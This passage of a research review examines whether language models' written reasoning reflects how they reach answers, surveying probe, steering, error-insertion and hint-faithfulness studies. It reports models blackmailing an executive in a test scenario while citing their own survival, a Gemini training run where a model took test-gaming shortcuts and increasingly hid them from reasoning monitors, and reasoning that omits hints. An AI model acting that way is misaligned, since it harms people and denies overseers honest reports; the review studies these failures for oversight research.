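The experiment doesn't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began. The researchers calculated the direction from activations at that point, but they applied it while the model processed the prompt and throughout the writing that followed, so the push could have affected the decision at any stage. Steering Qwen3-4B also worked better when the model wrote out its reasoning. On When2Call, the push towards using a tool changed 62% of decisions with written reasoning and 29% without it. If the reasoning were only for show, we wouldn't expect it to make the decision easier to change. The push may have had more effect because it acted on more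 tokens, or because the bad arguments in the text helped to change the decision.

### Predictable answers and settled answers

A model may still deliberate even if a probe can read its answer before the reasoning starts. People's decisions can be predictable too, sometimes because they depend on reasons that others know. A surgeon's colleague might read a patient's notes and predict correctly, nine times out of ten, whether the surgeon will operate, because he knows which facts she gives weight to. If the notes had mentioned a heart condition, she would have decided differently, and he would have predicted that as well.

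The sceptic can rightly point out that the colleague reads only the notes, whereas a probe reads the state of the system that makes the decision. If someone could read the surgeon's choice in her brain before she began to discuss the case, we would suspect that the discussion was for show. But she might still have weighed the reasons while reading the notes.

A language model has processed the whole prompt before it writes the first token of its reasoning. Qwen3-8B, one of the four models in the refusal study, has 36 layers, so it makes 200 × 36 = 7,200 updates to token vectors when it processes a 200-token request. In all four models, the probe's predictions were poor through most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end. We would expect this if the network brought the relevant facts together there, but it doesn't show that the network weighed them.

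*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes probes for detecting the considerations behind models' social judgements. The probes averaged 73.8% balanced accuracy at the last token of the prompt, before the models had written anything, and 71.1% just before the models gave their judgement. The considerations to be weighed may therefore be present from the start. Ri and colleagues say that being able to read an outcome from a model early is not in itself a sign of failure, because some requests are so clear that a model can decide them easily.

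Written reasoning may still be able to change an answer that was predictable before the reasoning began. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied five small models that had no special training in reasoning. On one task, judging whether a sentence contained an anachronism, probes could predict every model's answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, with an AUROC of at least 0.988. Yet when the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a misleading argument, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

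On logic problems, where written reasoning usually helped the models most, the early probes were much weaker, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.88. That fits the contrast between MMLU and GPQA.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which reasoning stops affecting the answer. They kept only cases in which reasoning had improved the response, and made three open models answer after each sentence of their reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on mathematics problems, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Before that sentence, the model often had some confidence in one or more other answers, then dropped them. Afterwards its answer rarely changed, although it often still wrote that it should check its work.

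On average, this sentence came closer to the middle of the reasoning than to the end, but its position depended heavily on the model. It usually appeared 13% to 23% of the way through the text for one of Google's Gemma models, and 43% to 68% of the way through for GPT-OSS-20B.

The researchers then changed a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. Only 61% of the answers stayed the same when the changes were in the text up to the decisive sentence, compared with 95% when they were in the text after it. The comparison isn't quite even, because in the second case the model could still use the correct earlier working. But the first result is hard to explain if the model had chosen its answers before it started writing.

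In some tasks, the model seems to decide very late. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model's decision at four points in its reasoning. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the text, no better than a prediction from text alone, and rose to 0.976 at the end. The final figure may be high only because the probe is detecting a conclusion that the model has just written down.

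A model may also drop its early leaning. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo examined six runs that ended with "drive", and in five of them the oracle read "walk" shortly before the model answered. Perhaps the written reasoning had overcome a strong leaning towards walking. But six runs are very few, and the oracle recognised "drive" in only three of them even when given activations from the answer itself.

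### What the probes may be reading

A probe that predicts an answer may be detecting something that is only correlated with the answer. For example, a refusal probe might detect that a request mentions explosives. Models often refuse such requests, so the probe would predict well even if the model hadn't decided anything. Ri and colleagues' control for wording used only the first word of the reasoning, so it doesn't rule this out. A stricter control would be to train a classifier on the words of the request and measure how much adding the activations improves its predictions.

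Cox and colleagues accept a version of this point. They think their probes probably found general concepts such as "implausible", which determine the answer when active in the context of a particular question, rather than a state that means "my answer is no". If those concepts affect the answer, the probe has found part of what the model bases its answer on, which may be more interesting than a finished decision. They found that steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering along random directions, although random directions also changed many answers in the smaller models. They had little success in steering the one reasoning model they tried.

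A probe may also detect what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles in which a model discusses several candidates before choosing one. They looked at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. A probe predicted which candidate the model would name next with 97% accuracy. A similar probe for the final answer was only 22% accurate, compared with 19% for guessing. Treating the first probe's output as the model's decision would have been wrong in almost every case.

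This doesn't explain away the MMLU results. In a second experiment, Han and colleagues used an attention probe like Boppana and colleagues' on another model, Qwen3-8B, and found the reverse. On MMLU questions, the probe predicted the model's final answer much better than the option it would mention next, and did far better than chance even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model got a question wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time. So the probe was not solving the questions itself, a possibility that Boppana and colleagues' random answers could not rule out. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they can't tell which change reversed the result.

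The answer a probe reads from a model may not be the one the model would give if it had to answer at once. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared what probes could read with the answer the model favoured at each point. Probes could recover information about carried digits both at the prompt and during the reasoning, but the model's favoured answer usually became reliably correct only near the end. Forcing the model to answer immediately is therefore a useful check on any probe, and it is the reason to take the MMLU result seriously.

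All these experiments used models with public weights, because researchers need access to the activations. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B are large, but most of the others have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the best current models are far more capable than any of them. Researchers could read answers to the same questions earlier in R1 than in the smaller models trained to imitate it, so stronger models may decide on more answers before they write anything. But people also give stronger models harder problems, on which written reasoning is more likely to matter.

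The experiments also mostly tested decisions with a few possible outcomes, such as choosing among four letters, refusing or complying, and using a tool or not. A reply to the laboratory's report isn't limited to a few options. The activations might determine early that the model will object to the figures, but not whether it will recommend nine or twelve or ask the laboratory which is right. A probe for "objects or doesn't object" would then detect an early decision and miss everything the model worked out later.

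### Reasoning in the activations

If a model's written reasoning is sometimes only for show, its actual reasoning may take place elsewhere. Wang's *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (April 2026) argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its activations. On this view, the model reasons through changes in internal states that carry its intermediate conclusions, and the written reasoning reports these changes only in part.

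Wang compares this with two rival views. One is that the written reasoning is the reasoning, so changing what it says should be the best way to change the answer. The other is that models do better simply because extra tokens allow extra computation, and that neither the text nor any particular internal state is special. The second view has some support, since even meaningless tokens help on some tasks. Wang replies that extra computation can't explain why particular internal states predict a model's answers, or why changing those states changes its reasoning.

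Wang tested methods based on text, on activations and on extra computation, while keeping total computation about the same. The methods based on activations did best on school mathematics problems. On those problems, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant activations also hurt performance less than removing the activations while preserving the text. Methods based on text did best on questions that required an explicit plan for finding information, and extra computation did best on harder mathematics. No type of method was clearly best at writing programs. Wang therefore defends the view as a starting assumption that can fail for particular tasks, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

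In one sense the view is true, since activations produce every token that a model writes. But on hard problems the model clearly also relies on the text. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it must produce a token. By writing down a result and reading it back, it can continue from there. A person doing long division on paper relies on the written digits in a similar way. The paper doesn't do the division, but if someone alters a digit halfway through, the answer will probably be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B's answers changed for the same reason when Scalena and colleagues altered the numbers in its working.

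This also explains why easy questions lead to more performative reasoning. A network that can reach the answer in one pass through its layers doesn't need to write out any steps, but training may still have led it to write a long text before answering, as it does with harder questions.

On the latent view, performative reasoning also doesn't show that a model failed to consider something. A chemist might notice the contradiction in the laboratory's report as soon as she reads it, then write a page comparing the two statements and concluding that they conflict. She did consider the conflict, even though writing the page played no part in her noticing it. Similarly, if a probe found the conflict in a model's activations before the model wrote anything, the reasoning it then wrote might be performative, but the probe's result would be evidence that the model had registered the contradiction.

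"Deliberated" is harder to justify, because the weighing has to affect the outcome. Suppose the model writes three paragraphs about whether to use nine or twelve, but already answers "nine" when forced to answer before the first. Those paragraphs probably didn't determine the answer. The model may still have weighed the reasons while processing the report, but finding "nine" with a probe wouldn't show whether it did. Changing the reasons in the report and checking whether the answer changes could.

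## Experiments with contradictions and altered reasoning

A model might register a contradiction and not mention it, or write that something is wrong for reasons unrelated to the text it received. Researchers have put contradictions into prompts and into models' own written reasoning to tell these cases apart.

### Conflicts in the prompt

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 sets of passages that contradict each other. About half of the sets had one right answer, which the model had to find. For the rest, the model had to write a summary that reflected all the passages. The table shows how often models found the right answer.

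| Kind of conflict | Best model | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential: premises or chains of reasoning lead to different conclusions | 44.3% | 24.8% |
| Misinformation: a false passage contradicts sound evidence | 61.5% | 27.5% |
| Temporal: passages carry different dates, and the answer depends on the time | 68.0% | 19.5% |

The best models here were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. A wrong answer also doesn't show that a model missed the conflict, since it may have detected the conflict and then relied on the wrong passage. Yang and colleagues didn't count how often models wrote that the passages disagreed, but they looked for the conflict in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the seven models.

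They paired each conflicting prompt with a consistent version and trained linear probes to tell the two apart. For most kinds of conflict, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle or late layers. The probes could detect conflicts with explicit markers, such as dates, in early layers, but inferential conflicts and misinformation only in later ones. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same pattern. So Llama-3.1-8B usually carried information that separated conflicting prompts from consistent ones, even though it gave the wrong answer most of the time.

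The probes may have detected something other than the conflict, such as the style of GPT-5, which wrote some of the conflicting passages. A stricter test would use pairs of passages as close in wording as the laboratory's report and the version with spare boxes.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much each passage contributed to a model's summary. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. A separate model scores how probable the summary is given various subsets of the passages, and a passage's contribution is the average improvement when someone adds it. For two passages, the first one's contribution is

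φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)],

where v is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens given those passages. Suppose v is −3 with neither passage, −1.5 with the first, −2.5 with the second and −1 with both. Then φ₁ is 1.5 and φ₂ is 0.5, so the first passage accounts for 75% of the total.

All seven models relied too much on whichever passage came first. When the passages described different people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of Llama-3.1-8B's summary, although an even share would have been about 34%. Shuffling the passages didn't remove the preference. If "all twelve" appears on the first page of the laboratory's report and "never opened three" on the fifth, a model with this bias might put twelve in its summary even though its activations encode the conflict.

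The researchers then steered two models towards the average of the activations that each passage produced on its own. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts and from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential ones. This suggests that the uneven use of passages caused many of its mistakes. The result doesn't show whether the state the conflict probes detected affects the answer, because the researchers steered along a different direction.

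*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses the phrase "knowing but not saying" for cases where a model has encoded a fact about its context that doesn't reach its output. Sometimes the simpler explanation is that the fact did reach the output scores but didn't change the top-scoring answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" to every question about whether something was valid, and was right exactly half the time. The margin between its scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger for valid cases, and ranked valid cases above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, where 1 would be perfect. But every margin was shifted towards "yes". When the researchers moved the threshold for a "yes", accuracy rose to 81%. The information had been lost only when software picked the top token. So before we say that a model registered the contradiction in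 the report and ignored it, we should check whether the contradiction made an objection more probable without making it the most probable reply.

A prompt can also contradict what a model learned in training. For example, a programming library might have replaced a function after the model was trained, so the documentation in the prompt disagrees with code that appeared thousands of times in the training data. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model's answer relied on the prompt or on its training. The probes worked very well on the kind of material they were trained on but often performed poorly on other kinds, so a probe trained on conflicts in medical texts might fail on laboratory reports. The probes transferred better in larger models.

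*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) presents a probe that checks at each token whether a conflict in the input is active in the model. A model can be said to have considered a conflict only if the conflict was active in it.

### Errors in the model's own reasoning

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with problems that a model had solved correctly in several written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They changed a number in some cases and, in others, inserted a confident wrong answer or ruled out the right one. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the error.

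| Tasks | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks they found harder. The kind of error doesn't explain this, because the rates differed even when Jia and Mu made the same kind of change. When they changed a number in Gemma's reasoning, Gemma followed the change in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on long arithmetic expressions. The pattern also appeared within MMLU, where all the questions have the same format. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

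The figures for the hardest tasks are probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, human annotators found that it had followed the error in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. But they found lower rates on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%), so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

These results fit the studies of early decisions, in which written reasoning mattered least on easy questions.

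Measuring how often the models noticed an error is much harder. Jia and Mu used another language model as a judge to separate open corrections from errors that the model silently ignored. They tried four versions of the judge's instructions on the same continuations, and the share it labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators, working from written definitions, agreed with each other on 97.4% of cases and found fewer open corrections than the study's main labels did. A claim that a model noticed its mistakes half the time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the judge counted as noticing.

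A model can also recover from an error without correcting it in the text. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of four open models. In one example, the mistake carried through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the user the right answer, $18. Three models trained to imitate R1 recovered this way in 55% to 78% of cases on school mathematics, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected 42.7% of the errors on the same problems and 81.9% on harder ones.

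A model that gives a right answer after a wrong calculation may have solved the problem again from the beginning, so the answer doesn't prove that it detected the error. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, leaving the model only the faulty reasoning to work from, and some answers were still right. But the model could have recomputed 3 + 4 from the figures in the text without detecting that the text gave the sum as 6.

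Their steering experiment is better evidence of detection. They averaged a model's activations while it wrote correct answers after faulty reasoning, and subtracted the average for correct answers after sound reasoning. When they converted this difference into scores for words, the top words included "wait", "however" and "nope", along with Chinese words for "but". Adding the difference to Qwen3-4B's activations raised accuracy on school problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50%. Steering with it also affected how well models found mistakes in reasoning that the researchers supplied.

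So a state associated with something being wrong can change a model's answer. The state may be a general tendency to doubt rather than a record of the particular conflict between 6 and 7, since adding it made Qwen3-4B more likely to reject correct solutions in a few tests.

Models recovered far less often from their own mistakes than from inserted ones. According to Phan and colleagues, when the four models' reasoning on an unaltered school problem reached a wrong conclusion, the models still gave the right answer in only about 5% to 11% of cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because models make their own mistakes on the problems that are hardest for them. Still, a model that catches an inserted error may miss the same error in text it wrote itself.

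Studies that insert errors into a model's reasoning may also underestimate how much the model relies on that reasoning, because inserted sentences can affect it less than sentences it generates itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a scenario where a model could blackmail an executive by threatening to reveal his affair. The researchers either inserted a sentence from outside, such as one they had written, or let the model generate many continuations and chose one with the meaning they wanted. Sentences from outside, expressing doubt or ethical concern for example, changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail entirely.

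### Backtracking and "wait"

When a model writes "wait, that's not right" in its reasoning, it seems to have just noticed a problem. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for what produces such sentences in three models trained to imitate R1. They had GPT-4o mark the places in 500 pieces of reasoning where a model dropped its approach and tried another. They averaged the activations at those places, including the token just before each change, and subtracted the overall average. On 50 new tasks, adding the resulting vector to the models' activations made them backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

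Backtracking therefore depends on an internal state that researchers can manipulate and that is present by the time the model starts to write the words. But the experiment also produced backtracking without giving the model any new reason to doubt its approach, so a model can write "Wait" because of an internal change unrelated to any mistake.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked a 7-billion-parameter model for a haiku about a quark, and researchers added the concept "antibiotic" to the model's activations. The model wrote that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected themselves, although the user had never mentioned antibiotics. It then produced a haiku about antibiotics to "address the correct topic." In another run, the model wrote "Wait, something is off" and then insisted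 on the injected topic.

In this case, the prompt did conflict with the altered activations, and the model's text mentioned both topics but gave a false account of where the conflict came from. Although nobody injects concepts into a model in ordinary use, the example shows that a fluent sentence about noticing a discrepancy can still misreport what the discrepancy is.

### Which sentences matter

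To find out whether a sentence affects an answer, researchers can go back to the point just before it and let the model continue many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this 100 times for each sentence in 20 pieces of reasoning, mostly to study a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of a different meaning, and compared the final answers with those the model gave when the original sentence was in place. The importance of a sentence is

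Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

summed over the possible answers a, where p(a) is the probability of an answer without the sentence and q(a) its probability with the sentence. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers without the sentence, and gives the first one 90% of the time with it. The importance is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the sentence changes nothing, the importance is 0.

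Sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or backtracked mattered more on average than those in which it recalled facts or calculated. The calculations were necessary, but the model would usually have done them anyway once it had written the plan.

One of the 20 pieces of reasoning contains a contradiction much like the laboratory's. The question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. At sentence 13, it began to convert the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits. The model then wrote that this disagreed with its earlier result, checked both conversions, and explained that 6 in binary is 110, so the leading zero of the first digit doesn't count.

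Sentence 13 greatly raised the chance of a correct final answer. Forcing the model to answer at that point would have hidden this, because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence started. Forced answering can therefore make reasoning look less important than it is.

The researchers also blocked the model's attention to single sentences and measured the effect on later ones. Blocking the sentence where the model decided to recheck its answer of 20 strongly affected the sentence where it noted the discrepancy. Blocking that second sentence affected the point where the model returned to the discrepancy before explaining it. The contradiction in the text therefore led the model to check its results and explain the mistake, but it didn't change the answer, which was already 19 when the model wrote about the disagreement. This is one example, and blocking attention puts a network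 into a state that never occurs in normal use, but Bogdan and colleagues found that the method broadly agreed with the results of resampling.

Other sentences matter very little. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and resampled until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. The sentences had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, much lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. A reader who took the reasoning literally would have concluded that the model weighed its survival against the harm to the executive, even though the statement about survival had almost no effect on the decision.

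### Reasoning that belongs to another problem

The most direct challenge to reading the text as thought comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small networks, with about 380 million parameters, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The networks learned from the records of a search algorithm called A*, which repeatedly explores the square with the lowest

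f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance already travelled to square n and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left. Each record lists the squares that the algorithm considered, so a program can check every step.

A network trained on 500,000 mazes and their solutions, without search records, solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same kind. With the correct records added to the training data, it solved 79.9%. The researchers then shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the search through a different maze. The network trained on these solved 83.3%, although none of the records it wrote before its answers was a valid search of the maze it was solving. On another kind of maze, accuracy was 56.2% with correct records and 89.1% with shuffled ones.

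So text before an answer can help a network even if the text is about something else. One possible explanation is that writing the text gives the network extra computation, which it may use to work on the real maze in its activations while it writes about another. Valmeekam and colleagues warn against treating such text as evidence of human-like thinking. The records from their small networks could mislead a reader, who would think that the network had searched the wrong maze and then guessed the right path.

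They also report an experiment on Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on a great deal of text, and say that their findings can extend to such models. The figures give that claim little support, because shuffled records never helped Qwen3-8B appreciably and sometimes did harm, while correct ones sometimes helped substantially. After training on solutions alone, it solved 99.7% of the mazes, so no kind of record could help it much. On mazes with longer corridors, it solved 78.2% after training on solutions alone, 99.3% with correct records and 76.6% with shuffled ones. On cave-like mazes, shuffled records cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 38.1%.

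Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, ran a similar experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 4,618 examples of another model's reasoning, altered in various ways, and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests.

| Reasoning used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Reasoning that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
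| "Wait", "but" and similar words removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the model without this training, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

The model learned well from reasoning with many wrong details. But when the steps came from other problems, it did worse than without such training, which is the opposite of what happened in the small maze networks. The result for "wait" shows that a model doesn't need to learn from such words to benefit from the rest of the reasoning, so their absence from a text is poor evidence that the model considered nothing.

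*Shape of Thought* (2025) likewise found that training on model-written reasoning, even when it ended in wrong answers, could work better than training on human-written reasoning. One bad step can lead to a wrong answer even when many other steps are good, so this result doesn't show that the content of the reasoning is irrelevant.

Models can also use reasoning that no longer reads as an argument. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed all the words from finished reasoning and rearranged the lines, and a model given the result still answered 83% of questions correctly. However, the model needed the numbers and the stated answer, so it may often have just picked out the answer. Li and colleagues' model did much worse after training on shuffled steps, presumably because it had to learn how to get from one step to the next.

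The maze results refute the assumption that text must be about a problem to help a network solve it, but they don't show that the reasoning of large models is unrelated to their answers. Jia and Mu's experiments test the connection more directly by changing the text during a run. On hard problems, the answers often changed too.

### The twelve samples

Suppose a model like those in these studies reads the laboratory's report and replies, "These two statements conflict. Which is right?" Yang and colleagues' probes make it likely that the model's activations contained information about the conflict, at least when both statements are in the same prompt. This is the second of the five claims someone might mean by "considered".

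It is less certain that the information produced the reply. Phan and colleagues showed that a state connected with errors can change a model's answer, but the errors they studied were in arithmetic and in the model's own reasoning. The steering test would have to target the state that carries the conflict in the report. It is a reasonable guess that the objection would then disappear, since a model that had not registered the conflict would have little reason to pick out those two statements from a long report.

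Whether other reasons would have led to another reply depends on whether those reasons are in the report or in the model's written reasoning. Twelve minus three is easy, so a model could probably reach its objection whatever its written reasoning contained, but the objection would still depend on what the report contained. If the model had to work out the number of tested samples from several tables, the written steps would be more likely to affect the reply, and the claim that the model deliberated in them would be easier to defend.

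None of these experiments bears on whether the model understands the report in Searle's sense.

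## What models say about their own thinking

Suppose the user asks the model afterwards whether it had thought about using nine instead of twelve, and it replies, "I considered both options." How far this should change her mind depends on how much more often the model would write that sentence if it were true than if it were false:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | true) / P(report | false)

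If a model would give the same account of its thinking 95% of the time whether or not the account was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader learns nothing about whether the account is true. If the model would give it 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 3, and even odds that the account is true become 3 to 1. To estimate these probabilities, researchers need cases where they already know what influenced the model.

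### How training shapes self-description

Language models learn from text full of people describing their own thinking. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model can learn from this text to act like someone who introspects, whether or not it can introspect. Developers then train the model on the kinds of answers they want, which can include answers about itself. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because of this training, without having inspected its own architecture. Training can also lead a model to claim or deny that it understands.

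The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether it understands language. When asked whether it understood English words, it answered yes. It also answered yes when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, adding that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense". The encyclopedia takes ChatGPT's failure to notice the inconsistency as a sign that such systems still needed improvement.

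But neither answer is much evidence about understanding. People who offer help in English normally say they understand it, and many writers on Searle say that programs understand nothing. A model that continued each conversation in the usual way would give both answers, whatever was happening inside it. According to the encyclopedia, later models may stop contradicting themselves like this. If developers achieve that by training a model to give only one of the answers, that answer will be no better as evidence.

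### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it. The faithfulness score is the share of these switches in which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

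*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the test used six kinds of hint, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so long, careful-looking reasoning is not evidence that a model has mentioned everything. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

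Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to the user's opinion, but 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

If a model doesn't acknowledge a hint, that is fairly good evidence that it didn't use the hint only when the model acknowledges most of the hints it does use. Suppose a model never claims to have used a hint that it didn't use. If it acknowledges 25% of the hints it does use, then by the formula a missing acknowledgement multiplies the odds that it used one by 0.75, which lowers a probability of 50% only to 43%. If it acknowledges 89.9%, the same probability falls to about 9%.

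The same model can disclose some influences on its reasoning far more often than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

The scores also depend on the method used to classify whether a model acknowledged a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance (κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

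A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint's influence in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise this influence and suppress any mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of what the reasoning contains. In either case, a user who sees only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

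*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to how these tests define faithfulness, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A detective might get a tip-off, find fingerprints that prove the case, and mention only the fingerprints in her report. The report is incomplete, but the fingerprints did convince her. Similarly, a hint might lead a model to look harder at option C and find a good reason for it. The tests show that the text left out something that affected the answer, but not that the reasons in the text had no effect.

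*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting into a model's reasoning a fragment that tells it to leave Einstein out of an answer where a reader would expect him. Some fragments gave a mild reason, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and others gave an extreme one, that the model hated humans. According to the paper, the fragments affected what models wrote, but the models did not disclose this. The influence was in the text just before the answer, so the models did not need access to their activations to report it.

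Models can misreport their reasoning without any planted influence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined cases where a model took a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it. To test whether models recognise such steps as they write them, the researchers showed them their own reasoning in a separate conversation and asked them to find illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found one in all 13 confirmed cases, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so its flags were weak evidence of an illogical step. A model that recognises a bad step on rereading may also have missed it while writing, as people often do.

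### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make a model less likely to mention what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

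Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model did not mention rose from

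100 × 0.112 ≈ 11 to 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46.

The number the model did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that it was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and Google did not use it for any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google now avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

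If people who rate a model's outputs prefer reasoning that looks balanced, training on their ratings will make sentences like "I considered both options" more common, whether or not the model does any more weighing.

### Injected concepts

A hint is in the text, so a model can mention it just by reading. Introspection would require the model to report something about its internal states that it couldn't get from the text. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four conditions for it:

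- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- The model doesn't infer it from its own earlier output.
- The model represents the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports it, and doesn't just put the state into words.

The last condition excludes a model that starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" and finishes it with "love" only because someone stimulated its activations representing love.

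In his main experiment, Lindsey steered a model towards a concept and tested whether it noticed. He got the vector for "bread" by comparing the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" with its activations on the same prompt about other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

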